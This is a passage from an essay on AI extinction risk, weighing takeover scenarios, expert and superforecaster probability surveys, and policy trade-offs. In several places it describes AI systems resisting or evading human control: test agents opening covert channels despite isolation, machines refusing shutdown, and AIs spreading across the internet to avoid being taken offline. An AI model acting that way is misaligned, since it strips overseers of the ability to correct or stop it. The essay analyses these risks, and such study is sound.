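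Even the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit critical of RAND, accepts part of this complaint. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, it objects that RAND's team tried to predict the plans of something vastly smarter than themselves and gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. But it concedes that calculation can do little to prove or disprove its own scenario either, and calls this "an inherently frustrating property" of the subject.

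The reply is more useful when broken into testable claims. Any method of killing everyone, known or not, takes time, materials and energy, and a machine would need power and repairs to survive afterwards. Researchers can measure how many laboratory experiments a better model saves, how long an automated factory runs before a person has to fix something, and how often AI systems get around a barrier in a way its designers hadn't considered. This sometimes happens in software. The agents in OpenAI's hacking test were supposed to be isolated from one another but invented a way to exchange messages. It would be good evidence for Soares if future systems produced similar surprises in chemistry or engineering with far fewer experiments than human scientists need, and evidence for Xing if they still needed years of trial and error.

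### Sudden attack or slow dependence

RAND assumes in its calculations that a hostile machine would start by killing everyone. The Existential Risk Observatory argues that people who seize power seldom start that way. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one for every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country of 9 million surrendered. A machine that could frighten humanity into submission at a similar rate would have to kill about a million people rather than all 8.3 billion. It could then do what it liked with the survivors, over any length of time.

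The example leaves out the German army, which had already overrun much of the Netherlands and could enforce the surrender. An AI without soldiers or robots could not occupy a country. Most of the Dutch also expected to survive the surrender, whereas people who believed that a machine meant to kill them all would have little reason to give in. But the Observatory is right that control and extinction are different thresholds. A machine with lasting control could spend centuries looking for the last survivors, so they would be less of an obstacle.

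People might also hand over that control themselves. Soares points to Elon Musk's plan for robots that build more robots. Once such robots can also build the factories and the power supply, he says, humanity may silently cross "the point of no return", after which the machines could refuse to be switched off. This is still far from happening. Musk has repeatedly missed his target dates for selling Optimus, a humanoid robot, and no robots yet build one another without people. How long robots would take to reach large numbers depends mostly on how fast they could multiply. A fleet of 10,000 would need almost 17 years to reach a billion if it doubled every year, but just over four if it doubled every three months.

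Machines could also destroy humanity slowly, without any rebellion. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did all that work, these institutions would have less reason to serve anybody, yet each decision to rely a little more on AI could look sensible at the time. One of the paper's co-authors, quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, thinks extinction could be more likely than not, whether it comes gradually like this or quickly through a rogue AI.

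Gradual dependence on AI would make RAND's requirements much easier to meet. People would have deliberately connected AI to the factories and the power grid, so it wouldn't need to break in. It could keep running without human maintainers because companies had found it cheaper to automate the maintenance. It would have less to hide, since people would have assigned it to build more robots. It might not even need the objective of causing extinction. RAND found extinction implausible in its three scenarios unless somebody intended it, but Soares expects that machines whose only goal was more computers would turn the world into a place where people can't survive. For that to kill everyone, the machines would have to control industry on a scale that only a long period of dependence seems likely to give them.

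The two kinds of scenario can also happen in sequence. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the machines gain wide authority and a robot economy before they release a biological weapon, so the attack is sudden but follows years of human dependence on them. This order fits RAND's analysis much better than an attack by an AI that still needs people to run its power stations. It also gives people more time to notice the danger, though they would have to recognise it in products they were glad to buy.

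Russell thinks that dependence could stop people from acting even when they recognised the danger. In Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, he imagines AI systems that shut down American air traffic control for several weeks. When the government tries to take them offline, they spread through the internet and can be stopped only by turning the internet off. He estimates that this would cost tens of trillions of dollars and that thousands or even millions of people would die as supply chains collapsed. Dario Amodei warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might be capable of "taking over" the internet within months, although Gulf News notes that some experts consider this far-fetched because the internet is so fragmented.

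Counting only the lives of people now alive, shutting down the internet would be worth it even if it killed a million people, as long as it removed a risk of extinction greater than about 1 in 8,300. A government would probably demand much stronger evidence than that, because the million deaths would be certain and immediate, while experts would still be arguing about the risk. A shutdown would also do more harm each year as hospitals, farms and banks came to depend more heavily on the internet.

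## What the probability estimates are worth

A government weighing a million certain deaths against a risk of extinction would want to know how big the risk was, and many estimates exist. Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts ran another round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute has questioned experts and superforecasters, first in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) and now in LEAP, its repeated survey. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for AI safety leaders answered a similar question. Hubinger and Hinton have also given their own figures.

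| Who answered | When | Outcome | By when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (1,321 of the 2,778 got this question) | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | December 2024 | The same | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| XPT superforecasters (88) | 2022 | AI causes extinction or cuts the population below 5,000 | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
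| XPT AI experts (29) | 2022 | The same | 2100 | Median 3% |
| AI safety leaders (59) | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, cause not stated | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI directly causes a global catastrophe | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills everyone | 2036 | More than 10% |
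| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills everyone | 2036 | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |

### One percentage, several meanings

About 10% appears in four rows of the table, with three different meanings. The 2024 researchers estimated the chance that AI ever causes extinction or something comparable. LEAP's experts estimated the chance that, if AI advances rapidly, it kills more than a tenth of humanity this century. Hubinger and Hinton estimated the chance that it kills everyone by 2036.

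The time limit alone makes a large difference. If a 10% risk per decade continued unchanged until 2100, it would add up to

$$1 - 0.9^{7.4} \approx 54\%$$

whereas 10% spread evenly over the rest of the century is only about 1.4% per decade. Nobody in the table claims that the risk is constant, but someone who reads "10%" twice and concludes that two people agree could be wrong by a factor of seven before considering how many people die. Even careful newspapers blur the dates. The summary above Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's figure as the risk "this decade", while the article itself correctly says the next decade.

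The outcomes differ just as much. The question at the summit didn't mention AI, and one respondent put most of the probability on indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapses. Another put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic harm" within five years from each of 18 kinds of AI risk. A million deaths or a loss of $100 billion would qualify as catastrophic harm, while LEAP's catastrophe would have to kill more than 800 million people, so the finding is less dire than it looks beside the estimates in the table.

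Medians and means also measure different things. If five researchers say 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 55%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.6%, close to the results of the 2023 survey. "The typical researcher says 5%" and "researchers average 16%" can both be true, and people on each side tend to quote the figure that suits them.

Small changes in wording can shift answers more than any of this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave dates more than 69 years apart for two milestones that sound nearly the same: machines doing every task and the automation of every job. If their dates depend that heavily on phrasing, their answers about extinction probably do too.

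### Who answers a survey about doom

People who go to an event about AI risk are more worried than people who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it started, in answer to almost the same question the researchers were asked in 2023. The summit of safety leaders has the same selection problem, since few people make a career of preventing a disaster they consider very unlikely. So do the video interviews with current and former AI company staff that the nonprofit Palisade Research released this autumn. In them, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says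 at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade admits that its sample is not representative.

The AI Impacts surveys are better because they start from a list of published authors. But in the latest round AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, about 10%. If worried researchers answered more often than calm ones, the results exaggerate the worry. Paul Christiano estimated the size of this effect in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 results. Suppose a share $p$ of all researchers give extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance, and suppose these researchers are three times as likely to respond as the others. Their share among the respondents is then

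$$\frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)}$$

In 2023 that share was about 40%, which would mean the true share was 18% (Christiano put it at roughly 20%). In the latest round it was 51%, so the true share would be about 26%. Such a bias would cut the headline result by about half, but about a quarter of AI researchers would still give at least a 10% chance to one of the worst outcomes imaginable.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that to prevent this bias in 2023, the organization withheld the topic from the invitation, paid people to take part and sent many reminders. A threefold difference therefore seems rather high, but nobody knows the true one. The survey probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it samples, and it's hard to say whether that raises or lowers the estimates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the survey's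 links to effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI with nuclear weapons as a threat to humanity's existence. The wording of the question also matters. According to Portfolio, only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers in another study named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. This is compatible with the survey's estimates, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance when asked and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes.

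Language models give the most uniform answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the same question the researchers had answered. The median was 10.0%, and nine-tenths gave figures between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. These answers are almost no evidence about the risk. The models learned from much of the same text, which very likely included reports of the surveys, so their answers together may be worth little more than a single independent estimate.

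### The tournament of 2022

The XPT's organisers tried to get more careful answers than a survey can. By Williams's count, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part from June to October 2022. They made forecasts, argued in teams, wrote down their reasons, and could revise their forecasts along the way. The organisers offered prizes for good explanations.

Paying people for accurate forecasts about extinction in 2100 is difficult, because they will probably be dead by then whether or not it happens. The organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring", in which people also predict the other forecasters' answers and earn more for getting close. The hope is that careful thinkers will converge on the truth, so that the best way to predict their answers is to work out the truth. But people could also score well by knowing the other forecasters. Hadshar, who co-wrote a summary of the AI results,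 reports that the participants with the best reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of the risk. However, superforecasters scored better because they were good at predicting one another, and they are a fairly small community whose members talk to each other a lot.

The tournament's questions about nuclear war used the same format, so the two dangers can be compared. All figures are medians, and the nuclear ones come only from superforecasters.

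| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear extinction, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

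Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe this century, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. The probability they gave for extinction from nuclear weapons was about 2% of the probability they gave for a nuclear catastrophe, while for AI the proportion was roughly 18%. They evidently thought that a nuclear war would nearly always leave survivors, and that an AI able to kill a tenth of humanity might well go on to kill the rest.

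Some of the figures don't fit together well. Superforecasters put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%, but their estimates for AI, nuclear weapons, disease and natural disasters add up to less than 0.5%. The organisers asked for the total separately, and medians don't have to add up, so the gap may be harmless. It may also mean that people can't tell 0.5% from 1% when neither number comes from a calculation.

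Forecasters who gave low estimates were not indifferent to the danger from AI. When Hadshar's participants divided an imaginary extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among different dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share of each. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when they allocated $50 billion from scratch at the end of the tournament.

### What LEAP's experts expect

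LEAP's ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and asked for separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress. In the slow case, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid case, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers:

| AI progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century |
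|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | About 30% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 67% |

The median expert also put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. The last column shows the share of the total risk that comes from AI, not the probability of an AI catastrophe, so 67% of a 15% risk is a 10% risk. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the 67% by dividing each panellist's AI risk by that panellist's total risk and taking the median of the results. Dividing 10 by 15 happens to give the same figure here.

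The median share of risk that panellists attribute to AI can differ from the median AI risk divided by the median total risk. Suppose three panellists give AI risks of 1%, 10% and 12%, and total risks of 10%, 12% and 30%. Dividing the median AI risk of 10% by the median total of 12% gives AI 83% of the danger. But the panellists' individual shares are 10%, 83% and 40%, with a median of 40%. For the same reason, dividing the slow scenario's 2% by 30% would not reliably give the experts' total.

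Panellists disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Those who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in everything else that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who attributed a small share to AI thought other dangers were substantial on their own. If a military AI system misreads a radar signal and two countries then exchange nuclear missiles, the first group might count the war as an AI catastrophe, while the second might count it as a nuclear one.

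Combining the two rows into one overall risk requires the probability of rapid progress. When LEAP began, news spread that this probability was 23%. But the survey had asked people what share of panellists would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality, as a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* shows. The 23% was therefore an average forecast of a future vote, not the probability of rapid progress. If everyone were certain that 23% of the panel would pick the rapid scenario, the chance that most of them would pick it would be zero. The Institute corrected its report. For people who accept the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, the second row is probably the more relevant, although that scenario also requires machines to match people at physical work, and a superhuman researcher in 2027 would not by itself meet that requirement.

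The panel considers smaller disasters likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public said 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happens, it has an even chance of coming by 2035. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks, with military systems next. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower.

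The other questions in the wave concerned politics and crime. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031, compared with $46 billion if progress is slow. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The panel also gave a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid progress, at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten biggest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. It gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this did not count because the models had already been released.

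### How the forecasters have done so far

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100, but the XPT also contained short-term questions. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the predictions. Superforecasters and experts on the relevant subject were almost equally accurate. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but as individuals they did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

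Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. The figures are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
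| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but they were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions that in 2025, a quarter of LEAP's experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%. AI solved one in September 2026.

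Even if superforecasters expected AI to progress too slowly, that explains little of the gap between their estimates of extinction and the experts'. The superforecasters who responded to a survey after the tournament had put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When the organisers told them to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, they raised it to 1%, while the experts went from 2% to 6%. Correcting the superforecasters' mistake about timing would therefore roughly quadruple their estimate and still leave it at a sixth of the experts'. Most of the remaining difference must come from what the two groups think such machines would do, which a mathematics benchmark can't test.

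The Institute also found essentially no connection between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk. The people who did best on the 38 questions were about as worried as the rest, so trusting the best forecasters does not settle the matter. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030.

Superforecasters seem to be adjusting their views. LEAP's panellists rate the impact they expect AI to have on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale in which electricity is level 8. The Forecasting Research Institute found that between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their ratings by 0.39 levels and experts by 0.20, which brought the two groups closer together.

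### Eight weeks of argument

Discussion might close the gap even if facts about the near future can't. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the experts in the worried group. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

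At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. After eight weeks, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

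Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. They disagreed far more about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

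The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even this would be expected to shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2. The reason is partly mathematical. People can't expect to be persuaded, on average, because if they did they should change their minds now. For example, a person at 25% might think there is a 20% chance of an answer that would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance of one that would raise it to 29.7%. The average is

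$$0.2 \times 6.2\% + 0.8 \times 29.7\% = 25\%$$

A single answer can therefore matter a lot to one person without bringing the two camps much closer, especially since mostly different answers would sway each group. Worried participants wanted to know about progress in alignment, while sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or a real machine seeking power. The attack on Hugging Face is closer to what the sceptics wanted to see than anything available in 2023, so asking the same 22 people again would be useful.

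Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups started from different assumptions. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group began from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. But the groups gave similar chances that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people miserable within the next thousand years. The worried group put the chance at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%, so the sceptics saw a serious danger but thought there was more time. The study's definition of existential catastrophe was also unusually narrow. It covered only extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a permanent loss of control to machines would not have counted by itself.

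### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the three sceptics of rapid self-improvement, think governments should ignore these numbers. In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say there are only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. You can count similar past cases, but they think no past case is similar enough. You can calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids by combining the rate of small impacts with the physics of large ones, but nobody has such a theory for AI. Or you can offer a judgment and ask people to trust it.

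The estimates vary widely. After months of trying to persuade one another, a quarter of the XPT's AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The written reasons didn't reveal any hidden expertise. One was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet, because computers run better in the cold.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record, which would normally help, cannot reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and reports it, and a second who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. Showing that the first is better would take around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a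 trillion under another.

This proves less than they claim, because we can test a forecaster more directly by counting how often the events forecast at 1% happened. If the true chances were one in a million, 300 such forecasts would almost certainly produce no events. If the chances really were 1%, that would happen only about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$), assuming the events are independent. A habit of serious exaggeration is therefore detectable. But skill at estimating small risks of coups and earthquakes may not carry over to AI, so their broader point still holds.

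They also suspect that most of the errors are overestimates. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens, which encourages forecasters to round up. They leave out reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a defensible political view, but it isn't evidence that the estimates are too high. The 2025 check also weakened their advice to trust superforecasters over AI experts, if anyone. It found no real difference between the two groups overall, and the experts did better on AI.

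Another problem, which a reader of the essay raised in a comment, is that a low estimate may assume people will act to prevent the disaster. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth but were confident that people would deflect it, they would put the chance of extinction close to zero. That low number would be a terrible reason to cancel the mission. Similarly, some of LEAP's panellists expected smaller AI disasters to trigger protective laws before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. If a government decided not to pass such laws because the panellists' estimates were low, it would remove one reason they were low.

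Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development and think such restrictions would probably increase the risk. Another reader asks how they can know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

### What a mistake would cost

In *Nature and the machines*, the philosophers Huw Price and Matthew Connolly respond to *Nature*'s editorial against talk of an AI doomsday. They argue that influential people and institutions have a duty to ask what happens if they are mistaken, and that *Nature* failed to do so. Their point also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor. An unreliable probability might be too low, and a government could lose far more by ignoring a real danger than by preparing for an imaginary one.

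An example with invented costs shows how far this argument goes. Suppose a government can require outside testing of the most capable models, which would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. The delay to useful medicines would cost 10,000 lives. Or it can join a long worldwide halt to AI development, which would cut the risk by half but cost 20 million lives in the same way. The table shows the expected number of lives each policy would save, out of the 8.3 billion people now alive:

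| Risk of extinction without the policy | Testing saves | A halt saves |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 830 | 4,150 |
| 0.38% (XPT superforecasters) | 3.2 million | 15.8 million |
| 3% (XPT AI experts) | 25 million | 125 million |
| 10% | 83 million | 415 million |
| **Cost in lives** | **10,000** | **20 million** |

Testing is worth its cost at every estimate except the first, and breaks even at a risk of about 1 in 83,000. Officials can support testing without believing the experts. Suppose they are 95% sure that the risk is one in a million and see a 5% chance that the experts' estimate of 3% is right. The average risk is then about 0.15%, and testing saves about 1.2 million lives in expectation. Price and Connolly are most persuasive on this point. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's rule that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible, officials would reject the testing requirement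 unless it had some other benefit.

The halt, by contrast, breaks even at a risk of 0.48%, which lies between the superforecasters' estimate and the experts'. The same officials, at 0.15%, should reject it. To justify it, they would need to give the experts about a 16% chance of being right, and they cannot determine from any track record or theory whether 5% or 16% is the right amount of trust. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument here, because 20 million deaths would depend on a number that nobody can defend to the people who would bear the consequences.

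An argument based on how much harm an error would do can also justify too much. If the loss includes everyone who might ever be born, even a one-in-a-trillion risk can outweigh any harm to people alive today. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. The table avoids this problem only by leaving out people not yet born.

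It also assumes that both policies work. If careful countries joined a halt and careless ones carried on, the halt could raise the risk, and then a higher estimate of the danger would be a reason against the halt. This may be part of why AI researchers disagree about what to do. When AI Impacts asked them in December 2024 what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace and 34% a slower one.
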